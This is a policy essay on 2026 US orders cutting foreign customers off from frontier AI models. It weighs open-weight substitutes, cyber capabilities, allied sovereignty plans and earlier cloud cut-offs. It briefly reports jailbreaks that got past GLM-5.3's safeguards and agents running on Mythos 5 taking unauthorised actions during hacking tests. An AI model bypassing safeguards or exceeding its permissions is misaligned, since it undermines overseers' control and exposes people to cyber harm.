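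A head start for defenders is meant to be temporary, so it has not failed when a substitute arrives and ends it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe an example from Anthropic, their employer, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The company restricted access to Mythos Preview in April, and the trusted defenders in Project Glasswing used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that could also build complete attacks by itself.

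Cutting off foreign defenders works against this aim. The European Commission had confirmed ENISA's access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, a week before CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3. ENISA therefore spent almost the whole head start waiting, although the June order explains only part of the delay. Leicht suggests a less public reason for a government to want the head start. An intelligence agency that knows of secret software flaws would like to learn which of them a new model can find, so that it can use them before anyone repairs them. Such an agency would want foreign defenders to wait.

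Bargaining depends on the customer's fear of losing access. Leicht expects the US government to use access to AI models in unrelated disputes, much as it has threatened to stop sharing intelligence during trade talks. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that this leverage will last only while the American lead is large enough to make access valuable and the terms are credible enough for allies to stay. A ministry that would need three months to rebuild its software around another model has a strong reason to give way, but once a cut-off has forced it to rebuild, later threats will have much less effect.

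### Capability gap times months

A simple way to estimate the gain from a cut-off is to multiply the capability gap between the lost model and the best substitute by the number of months the gap lasts. If open-weight models take *L* months to match a new model and the lab cuts the customer off *d* months after release, the gain lasts *L − d* months, or zero if the match came first. For example, if the lab cuts the customer off two months after release and an open-weight model matches the lost one six months after release, the gain lasts four months.

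The gap between the lost model and the best substitute may shrink before it closes, which reduces the cut-off's effect. If the lost model scores 8 points higher on some test and the gap stays the same for four months, the total effect is 4 × 8 = 32 point-months. If a better open-weight model halves the gap after two months, the four-month total falls to (2 × 8) + (2 × 4) = 24 point-months.

A customer's best substitute may be another closed model rather than an open-weight one. In June, foreigners could still use Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the bank lost only the difference between Fable 5 and those models. If an order had covered every American model on an American server, the bank would have been left with open-weight models and would have lost more over the same 18 days.

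An average score can also hide whether a substitute can do the specific thing an attacker needs. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's July model on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages inside the Chrome browser. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The strongest models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. Kimi K3's overall score of a little over 30% suggests it is weaker at hacking, but it would have been no use to someone who needed arbitrary code execution. For a specific misuse, it therefore makes more sense to count the months until a substitute can do that one thing.

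Some customers also regain access through resellers. If half of those a lab excludes do so, the cut-off probably achieves less than half of what it would if none did, because the people most determined to misuse a model will try hardest to return.

All this describes the loss of a single model, but a company that Anthropic excludes because of its Chinese owners also loses every later Claude model. By the time an open-weight model matches the one it lost, Anthropic has released a better one, so the company stays several months behind for as long as the rule remains in force and open-weight models trail Claude. A permanent exclusion therefore achieves far more than an 18-day order, and also does far more harm to an innocent customer.

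### How far behind the substitutes are

The six-month lag in the example was an illustration. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the actual lag in early December, using an index that scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, it counted the days from when a public closed model first reached the same score to when the open-weight model's weights were released. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model overall, was 64 days behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 when it came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out.

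If an open-weight model matched Fable 5.1's score 64 days after Fable 5.1's release, a customer whom Anthropic cut off two months after that release would have had to wait only about three more days for a model with the same score.

The June order delayed foreign access by 18 days. Raschka's dates also show that if it had stayed in force, foreigners would have waited at most 145 days for a free model as strong as the original Fable 5, because Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 did. The wait would have been shorter for those content with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released widely in July.

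Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports on its page *Open-weight models* that the general lag between open-weight models and the strongest models averaged about three months in October 2025 and four months between January and May 2026. It puts the four-month gap at 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These scores are uncertain, though. Kimi K2.6, the highest-scoring open-weight model in the May data, got about 152, but its range of plausible scores reached 159, just above GPT-5.5's score of about 158.

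The lag is longer for hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2 did as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which might take a human expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open-weight models seemed to be catching up. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch's hacking index. It scored 160, against 165 for Mythos Preview and 171 for the best closed models. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap has widened again.

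| Ability | Open-weight model | Lag | Gain from a cut-off in month 2 | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | 64 days | About 3 days | Raschka |
| General | Best models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | 2 months | Epoch AI |
| General | Amazon Ergo, at release | 175 days | Nearly 4 months | Raschka |
| Visual and spatial reasoning | Several, September 2026 | About 7 months | About 5 months | Epoch AI |
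| Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | 2 months | AISI |
| Hacking, long attacks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months | Nearly 5 months | AISI |
| Hacking, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | 4 to 5 months | Mantell and Stewart |

Amazon Ergo is the best American open-weight model, which matters to customers whose clients or regulators won't accept a Chinese one. In June, those customers would have had much weaker options, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from August 2025. It scored about 17 points below GPT-5.5 on Epoch's index, twice the usual gap.

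Estimates of how far open-weight models lag depend a good deal on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. A lab can prepare its model for a public test, even by accident, if the questions end up in its training data. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private. The longer estimates are therefore probably nearer the truth for difficult work, although AISI thinks its own method slightly overstates the lag because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models.

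The gap also varies across CAISI's tests, which range from hacking to school mathematics. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on known browser flaws | 21 | 38 | 57 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39 | 48 | 66 |
| Rewriting a program in another language | 42 | 61 | 80 |
| Science olympiad problems | 75 | 80 | 83 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91 | 91 | 93 |
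| Competition mathematics | 99 | 97 | 100 |

A foreign university that used the lost model to answer science questions would hardly notice switching to an open-weight model, though the easier science tests can't measure a gap between the strongest models because every model gets nearly everything right. A security firm would notice immediately, so cut-offs are most effective on the abilities governments worry about most. A lab gains very little by refusing to supply a hotel chain's chatbot.

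For attackers, however, the table exaggerates the gap. CAISI turned off the American companies' outer safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, but the public gets the models with those safeguards on. An ordinary Fable 5 customer who asks for attack code gets an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 never refused during ten attack-building tasks. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic has a commercial reason to publish that comparison, but AISI also found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro barely got in its way. An attacker may be better off with a weaker model that complies than with a stronger one that refuses, in which case banning him from the public version of Fable 5 takes very little from him. This reasoning doesn't apply to Mythos 5, which runs without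 the classifiers.

### What the months are worth

Uren (2026) was about three months early when he argued on 26 June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had made the debate over who should have Mythos irrelevant. The Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies had just warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks, and Uren took this to mean that they no longer thought anyone could keep these abilities from attackers. But GLM-5.2 scored 21% on the browser attacks, against Mythos Preview's 57%, and Epoch AI still found that summer that the strongest hacking abilities were available only through the labs' access programmes. GLM-5.3 came close to closing the gap in September.

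By then, people could see what happened when an open-weight model had roughly these abilities. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's argument from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. He had expected more security incidents as existing trouble accelerated, but no sudden change in kind. Then came a run of critical flaws in widely used software, which people called Black October. Lambert still mostly holds his view, though he admits he is nervous, and he now thinks "fine" was a poor word for an expensive overhaul of how companies maintain their software.

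Many disclosures are a sign that defenders are finding flaws, so Black October doesn't settle the matter either way. An experiment by Epoch's researchers is more informative. They used GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped to users. For six releases the model turned the fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. In the attack Lambert describes, the attacker could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited a certain web page, though he points out that the attacker still has to build that page and get people to visit it.

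If Lambert is right, each month of delay is worth less than Anthropic implied in April, when it warned that the fallout for economies and public safety could be severe. The Firefox result also raises a more practical problem for defenders, because finding a flaw during the head start doesn't protect anyone until the repair reaches users, and publishing the repair can show attackers where to look. A few months' head start may be enough for a browser that updates itself, but it is much less useful to a hospital that installs updates once a year.

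### Whether customers switch

A lag limits what a cut-off achieves only if customers are willing to use the substitute. The rush to rival models during the June shutdown suggests that some are. Within two weeks of its release, GLM-5.2 was among the ten most-used of the more than 400 models on the marketplace OpenRouter, according to *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). Microsoft was also considering Chinese models for its own platforms, according to the same article.

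These signs are weak evidence of how much of the switching the order caused. American customers were already moving to Chinese models before the order, and GLM-5.2 was new and cheap, so they had other reasons to try it. OpenRouter's customers also switch more readily than most, since the service is designed to make changing models easy. A bank that must validate every model before using it moves more slowly, and in June it had 18 days to switch. Most such customers would have used Opus 4.8 during that time.

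Reputation also mattered. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as matching Opus 4.8 on long autonomous tasks and winning praise in Silicon Valley while officials were still debating how to release Fable 5. CAISI's later tests were less favorable, but customers choose based on what they believe at the time, and in late June they were reading that a free Chinese model was as good as the best American one they could still buy.

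Lower prices may keep some customers who switch from coming back. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair could always solve. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A company that switches reluctantly during a shutdown may find the cheaper model good enough for most of its work and return to the American one only for the hardest jobs.

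### Whether the lag will last

Critics argue that cut-offs send customers to rivals and push other countries to build their own models. Chicago Policy Review adds that American labs depend on worldwide sales to pay for the next generation of models, so a government that restricts access too broadly may speed up the development of the alternatives it fears.

A customer that switches to an open-weight model may bring its developer little revenue. A company that downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it on its own machines pays Z.ai nothing, and if it rents the model from a hosting firm, most of the money may go to the host. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, although it had doubled every year since 2022. Popularity can still bring in money from investors. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion at its stock market listing in January 2026 to $65 billion in mid-July, according to CAISI, and the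 company planned a second listing to raise more. The June order may have helped a little at the end of that rise, but most of the rise probably came from the models themselves.

Supporters of restrictions reply that the substitutes stay behind because their makers depend on American technology. Leicht estimates that the companies following the leading labs are six to nine months behind, and attributes part of their success to distillation, which needs more or less free access to the stronger model. These companies also need advanced chips, which BIS's November rule makes harder for Chinese companies to rent abroad. With fewer chips, a lab would probably take longer to produce each new model.

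Slower releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model were as good as before. Suppose an open-weight lab releases a model every six months, and each is two months behind the best closed models when it comes out. Closed models keep improving, so the lag grows to eight months before the next release and averages five. If the lab releases only once a year, the lag grows to fourteen months and averages eight. A customer cut off at an average moment would then wait about three months longer for an open-weight model as good as the one it lost. Other Chinese labs would fill some of the gap with their own releases, unless they lost their chips too.

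If the supporters are right about chips and distillation, chip controls and action against distillers do more to preserve the American lead than cutting off ordinary customers. The Lisbon bank isn't training a rival model, so refusing it doesn't widen the American lead over Moonshot, and it gives the bank a reason to learn to use Moonshot's model.

There is also a limit to how much restrictions on China can lengthen the wait. Even if every Chinese lab stopped publishing weights, foreigners could still download Amazon Ergo, which Raschka in early December placed about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. The US government could press Amazon to hold back its next model, as it pressed OpenAI over GPT-5.6, but it couldn't recall the copies of Ergo already downloaded.

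## How do cut-offs affect allied countries' trust and plans?

The US government lifted the June order after 18 days, and allied customers regained access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. But their governments had learned that Washington would bar its closest allies from a model on the same terms as China or Russia. Since then, Britain and the EU have tried both to get more access to American models and to depend on them less.

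### What allies lost

Rieger (2026) reports in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* that Anthropic gave Canada's government access to Mythos in June, less than two weeks before the US order came later that month. Organisations in Australia, New Zealand, Japan and India had reportedly joined Project Glasswing ten days before the order. The order covered all four of the US's Five Eyes partners, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*. The EU lost the place in Glasswing that Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

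On 16 June, a minister told the House of Lords that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government, was one of a handful of organisations that had both models before their release (Hansard, the official record, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). She said the government was in touch with Washington, but didn't say whether AISI still had the models.

Digital Watch reported that the order had also affected AISI, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* says AISI could still test Mythos 5 while Anthropic restricted it to selected American organisations. Both may be right if AISI lost the model on 12 June and regained it with the first American organisations. AISI had used Mythos 5 by early August, since eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes unauthorised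 actions by agents running on the model during AISI's hacking tests.

In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to a Financial Times story summarised in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A less political explanation is that Anthropic had paused some outside hacking evaluations after the agents misbehaved. The gap also seems to have lasted for only one model, since *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) describes the institute's test of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. Still, Anthropic gives Britain access voluntarily and can reconsider with each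 release.

### Britain's request for an exemption

Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, asked Washington to exempt British people and companies from the order. Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026), a repost of a New York Post story, quotes an American official who said that exempting any country, even a G7 member, would be "completely illogical". City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a source who gave Britain "zero chance", and says officials were more likely to lift the restrictions worldwide than for particular allies.

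Whether an exemption would have been illogical depends on what the order was for. If officials feared the jailbreak, they were right that it would work as well in London as in Moscow, but it would also work in Chicago, and the order let Americans keep the model. If officials feared that foreign military intelligence would get Mythos 5, they could easily have defended exempting a short list of allied agencies, because they had already approved a list of Mythos users that included many foreign names. City AM also reports that the original aim was to make Anthropic withdraw the models altogether. That aim best explains the refusal, because an exemption for Britain would have given Anthropic a reason to keep them running.

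At their meeting in France that week, the G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give some countries or companies a way round the restrictions. President Macron expected progress within weeks, according to Stargardter (2026), in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The scheme was still only under discussion on 2 July, when Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warned that it would increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without. The order was no longer in force by then, which had probably removed much of the urgency.

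Some British commentators expected Britain to get better access than its neighbours. The New Statesman (2026) describes a scenario, *Europe 2031*, in which countries get AI according to how close they are to Washington, with Britain in the top tier through the Five Eyes and most of Europe in the second. The June order made no such distinction. When Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos 5 two weeks later, every organisation on his list was American.

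### What governments said

Serving officials mostly kept their criticism polite. Macron was the sharpest, calling the American reaction "strictly nationalist" in some regards. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but Canada would be wrong not to learn the lesson and diversify. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports both remarks. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, complained correctly that everyone in Britain had lost the most advanced AI in the world, though everyone in America had lost it too.

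The more dramatic warnings came from people outside government. Bruno Retailleau, a former minister who is running for the French presidency, said that a nation that depends on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, said that Britain could not carry on like this and remain sovereign. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, spoke of a "massive wake-up call", but his company competes with Anthropic and stands to gain if Canadians heed the warning.

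### What they did next

The European Commission published its main response, the *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 7 July. By the end of 2026 the Commission and ENISA are to write a "Blueprint" on how labs should give European organisations access to models with strong hacking abilities, with criteria for each kind of organisation. It should also set out what the EU will do if a lab or a foreign government withdraws access. The Commission will look into buying access jointly with member states. The Lisbon bank could reasonably hope to qualify under the Blueprint's criteria, because EU cybersecurity law treats banking as a critical sector.

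The Blueprint will be guidance, so no lab will have to follow it, and The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* notes that the whole plan has no legal force. The plan also has little funding. The Commission says that building frontier models in Europe would take hundreds of billions of euros, only partly from public funds. The investments it gives as examples total €300 million, or about $342 million. Meta expects to spend about that much each day on capital investment this year, or around $125 billion in total.

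Britain's figure is larger, at £1.6 billion. The minister told the Lords that £500 million of this was for direct investment in British AI firms and £1.1 billion for a hardware plan, including up to £400 million to buy new types of chip. She spoke four days after the order, so the government had presumably planned the spending beforehand. Lord Tarassenko proposed that the Alan Turing Institute, the national AI institute, lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". The minister promised to raise the idea with her department.

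The minister argued that sovereignty meant having leverage, which a country gets by owning technologies "that no one else can do without". The House of Commons science committee criticised this approach in a report on 7 July. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (Information Matters, 2026) quotes the committee's warning that partners could cut Britain off from AI at their "whim". *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (Oxford Martin School, 2026) reports an estimate by researchers who had briefed MPs the day before that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control of only about 0.1%. If so, others could in principle switch off about 39 of every 40 AI chips in Britain. The technology secretary afterwards told the committee that she wanted sovereign capability in frontier models as well as chips and computing power (Beyond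 the Vote, *Science, innovation and technology Committee*), going further than the minister had in June.

Rather than wait, a group of British companies including the defence contractors BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced that it would help design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The label is ambitious for a project with no public budget on the scale of the American labs'.

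Much of this had begun before June. In February the Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to develop large European models, and in April its AI Office asked experts how Europe could secure access to any frontier model. That same month, Britain's technology secretary promised to work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects. The order gave supporters of these projects a better argument, but it isn't clear that it got them much more money.

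### Weaponised interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains this kind of leverage. Most of the world's payments and data pass through a few network hubs, because new users gain most by joining where everyone else already is. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. One of their examples is SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to arrange payments. The US government searched SWIFT's records for terrorist funds after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

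American AI labs are hubs because hardly anyone else can afford to build a frontier model. The June order was a direct use of the chokepoint effect, the power to deny others access to a hub. The US government also has a weaker form of the panopticon effect, the power to gather information through a hub, because Anthropic keeps its customers' traffic for a time and has promised to report malicious activity to the government.

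When a country uses a hub in this way, others see the danger of depending on it and look for ways around it, and the leverage shrinks as they find them. Macron made roughly this argument when he said that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that it could be shut off at any moment. Investors had a similar concern. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote that the order was bad news for American technology firms if it proved more than temporary, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026).

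Kerry has seen foreigners lose trust in the United States before. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked files about American surveillance of internet traffic. President Obama assured Americans that one of the programmes didn't apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. The administration then declassified a good deal of material, appointed independent reviewers and added safeguards for foreigners. The distrust lasted anyway, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down the arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

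Europe's customers didn't leave after the leaks, although Kerry presents the episode as a warning. European companies bought more American technology even though European officials distrusted it for over a decade. European providers' share of Europe's cloud market fell from about 29% in 2017, four years after the leaks, to about 15% now, according to the Commission's figures in The Record. Three non-European companies have more than 70%.

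Allied governments have behaved much the same way since June. ENISA took up access to Mythos 5 once it could. The Commission's Blueprint is mainly a plan for getting more American AI, with some preparation for losing it. Roberto Viola, a senior Commission official, presented Europe's sovereignty policy as trusted cooperation with the United States, but warned that limits on access could make the policy more defensive (Dinzeo (2026), in *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*). Neither Anthropic nor any government seems to have published figures on how many allied companies came back, so the evidence on ordinary customers is thin.

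Defenders of the order are therefore probably right that, in 2026, allies have few alternatives and mostly returned. But buyers who return for lack of a choice may leave in later years if they get one. A rival to Amazon's cloud takes many years to build, while open-weight models have been arriving within months of the closed models they match. The leverage can also shrink without customers leaving. A ministry that keeps a second model tested and ready can go on paying Anthropic and still have much less to fear from the next letter.

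Countries outside the American alliance can hedge against cut-offs more easily because they have fewer objections to Chinese models. RUSI notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, and that Huawei is marketing DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords that Britain should not rely on Chinese open models "for obvious reasons". The United States therefore has the most leverage over its closest allies, which it has the least reason to threaten.

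### Import deals or a joint model

In *Import Imperatives*, written before the cut-off, Leicht advised middle powers (rich countries without frontier labs) to import AI carefully rather than build their own. He described three risks. A supplier may raise its prices, which a customer can counter by keeping other suppliers available. It may ration its service when chips are short, which a country can guard against by using data centres in several places, including some at home. It may also cut the country off altogether. Leicht called this a "nuclear option" that would damage the exporter's credibility for a long time, and admitted that nobody could avoid the risk entirely. To reduce it, he recommended secure national data centres for the most sensitive work and a weaker fallback model from a close ally, such as one from France's Mistral. He wanted governments to negotiate these protections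 in framework agreements with the labs, and let companies buy under those terms.

Few of these measures would have kept the Lisbon bank on Fable 5 in June.

| Protection | Would the bank have kept Fable 5? | What it would have had |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with several American labs | No | Other American models, unless Washington restricted those too |
| Fable 5 on servers in the EU | No. AWS revoked it in every region, including Stockholm | Older Claude models |
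| An agreement between Portugal and Anthropic | No. Anthropic would still have had to obey the order | Whatever the agreement promised as a replacement |
| A European fallback model | No | A weaker model that Washington couldn't switch off |
| Trusted-partner status from the US government | Yes, if Washington honoured it | Fable 5 |

Buying from several American labs also gives less protection than it seems to, because the same government has authority over all of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was also restricted for twelve days, according to Information Matters, and for a few days in late June the US government was holding back both companies' newest models.

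A week after the order, Leicht told Reed (2026) that a group of allied democracies could take the more drastic step of building their own frontier model, which he estimated would cost about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, the same as Meta's capital spending. The group might include Europe, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and he thinks they could afford it together. But he expects the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, so by his reckoning it is already close to $600 billion.

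Leicht doubts it will happen. He can't think of a treasury that would happily pay for a model with no clear buyers. The project would also need about 3 million of Nvidia's advanced chips and, at least to begin with, American coding agents to write its software. Washington could withhold both, and could also retaliate with tariffs or by sharing less intelligence. The Oxford researchers propose something similar, a consortium of countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea on the model of Airbus or the physics laboratory CERN. But Airbus and CERN never depended so heavily on a single foreign supplier.

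Leicht still prefers a division of labour in which allies supply machinery, data centres and manufacturing to an American-led industry. Whether allies should instead pursue a joint model depends on how much a lag of a few months matters. If a new material takes two years to reach the market anyway, a country that discovers it three months late loses little, and Mistral or an open-weight model is enough insurance. If AI speeds up research and manufacturing enough, each early discovery helps to produce the next, and the lag grows into a permanent disadvantage. Leicht thinks a joint model is worth its price only in the second case.

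*In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (Chatham House, 2026), published nine days before the order, set out another choice. Middle powers could align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access, or they could coordinate with one another. The essay favored coordination and warned that alignment wouldn't guarantee access in a crisis. That warning proved right in June, when Britain's closeness to Washington didn't get it an exemption. Coordination at the G7 didn't clearly work better, since the order ended after talks between Anthropic and the Commerce Department. The essay's more modest proposals, such as sharing warnings about attacks and forming joint response teams, don't depend on American consent and would have been some help to an allied hospital that had just lost hope of getting Mythos.

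RUSI is more worried about who sets the rules. It argues that treating access as a security matter produces fragmentation, since every lab invents its own tiers and refused applicants have nowhere to appeal. The resulting exclusion pushes other countries towards national models or open weights. RUSI considers capture the most serious risk, because a lab negotiating alone with its government can't easily resist pressure on what it sells and to whom. Anthropic's concessions on 30 June fit that description. RUSI proposes a shared, published standard for access, which labs could cite when an official presses one of them. A standard might not have stopped Lutnick, who could threaten legal penalties, but it would have made clearer what he was departing from.

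### What a credible promise would need

A lab can't promise foreign customers continued access on its own. Anthropic wanted to keep serving foreigners in June but still switched the models off within hours of the order. Microsoft has gone further than most companies by publicly pledging to go to court if any government orders it to stop its cloud services in Europe, according to RUSI. But lawsuits are slow, and Legion LegalTech's case against the June order was still pending when the models came back.

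The promise therefore has to bind the US government, and a letter or an announcement wouldn't do that for long. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions. The nearest precedent for trusted-partner status is the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers for chip exports. The next administration dropped it within months. An act of Congress would be harder to undo, and it could name the allies covered and list the only grounds for cutting them off. Kerry also wants legislation, but he has in mind a general law on reviewing models, which would help allies mainly by making American decisions more predictable.

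In return, Washington would want allies to vet their own users and remove any that turned out to be a risk, because its suspicions about one South Korean company had strained its relations with Anthropic before the order. The Commission's Blueprint is supposed to include security criteria of this kind, and could become Europe's part of the deal.

Allies would also need some way to penalize a broken promise. The British minister's idea of owning technologies that others need is meant to provide one, as is Leicht's advice to control bottlenecks in the supply chain. Since August the Commission has been able to fine AI developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and order a model off the European market. These powers are a poor response to a cut-off, because using them would punish the lab for its government's decision and take another model away from European customers.

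An ally's surest protection would be a copy of the weights in a data centre it controls. The Oxford researchers' warning about who controls the servers applies to weights too, since a copy in an American company's data centre in Britain could become unusable on orders from abroad. Export law clearly covers weights, so the US government would have to license the transfer, which seems unlikely after June for a model like Mythos 5. Even a licensed copy would be out of date within a few months unless the lab kept sending newer versions.

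## What do earlier cut-offs from cloud and software services show?

Technology companies were cutting off foreign customers long before the June order, mostly from email, file storage and business software. In the five cases below, some customers got no warning and others got as much as two years. In several cases, the supplier went further than the law clearly required.

### An Indian refiner

Nayara Energy owns about 8% of India's oil-refining capacity and about 7% of its filling stations, according to S&P Global. On 18 July 2025 the EU put the company on its sanctions list, mainly because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it, according to WorldECR (2025). Rosneft's stake is just under the usual 50% threshold for ownership tests, but the sanctions applied regardless because the EU had named Nayara itself.

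By Monday 28 July, Microsoft had suspended Nayara's services. Employees lost Outlook and Teams, and the company temporarily switched to the Indian provider Rediff (Outlook Business, *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*). Nayara complained that Microsoft was also keeping it from its own data, even though it had fully paid for its licences (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). It called the suspension abrupt and said Microsoft was relying only on its own reading of the EU rules.

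Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court for breach of contract. The court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July, and Microsoft restored all services on Wednesday morning, before the hearing, according to Rediff (2025). The judge closed the case, allowed Nayara to return to court if the problem recurred, and told Microsoft to deal with any further concerns. So no court decided whether the sanctions had required the cut-off.

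EU sanctions probably hadn't required Microsoft to cut Nayara off, at least not so plainly that it had to act without warning. Nayara was still on the EU's list when Microsoft restored service, and an Indian court can't make a breach of EU law lawful. EU sanctions bind companies in the EU and business done there, so an American company with European subsidiaries has to work out which of its dealings with an Indian customer they cover. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* reports that Microsoft was still discussing the matter with the Europeans when it restored access. Microsoft could have had that discussion before cutting Nayara off.

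The harm to Nayara from losing the software is hard to separate from its other problems that month. The company was also cutting refinery output, which Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes to a lack of storage and to shipowners who wanted out of their contracts.

### The prosecutor's mailbox

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes and similar offences. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his former defence minister. President Trump responded in February 2025 with sanctions that named the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan.

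That May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. According to the summary in heise online's *Criminal Court*, his British bank accounts were also frozen, and some of the court's suppliers were holding back for fear of American action.

Microsoft (2025) answered on 28 May that it had been in touch with the court since February "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". It said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. Its president, Brad Smith, repeated this to journalists a week later (heise online, *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*). The two accounts can be reconciled, because the Associated Press was writing about one man's mailbox and Microsoft was answering about the institution's contract. Microsoft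 did not say in either statement who disconnected Khan.

British MPs tried to find out who had made the decision. In February 2026, Microsoft's Hugh Milward told them it had been the court's (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). When an MP insisted that Microsoft had had to follow the sanction, he replied "We did", then compared the court to Parliament, whose own staff decide which members have working email. Microsoft later asked Parliament to correct his evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, so it has partly taken back the best direct testimony on who decided.

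Whoever disconnected the account, they did so after some weeks or months of discussion, and the rest of the court's service kept running. This was the narrowest of the five cut-offs, but the court still drew a conclusion about all its American software.

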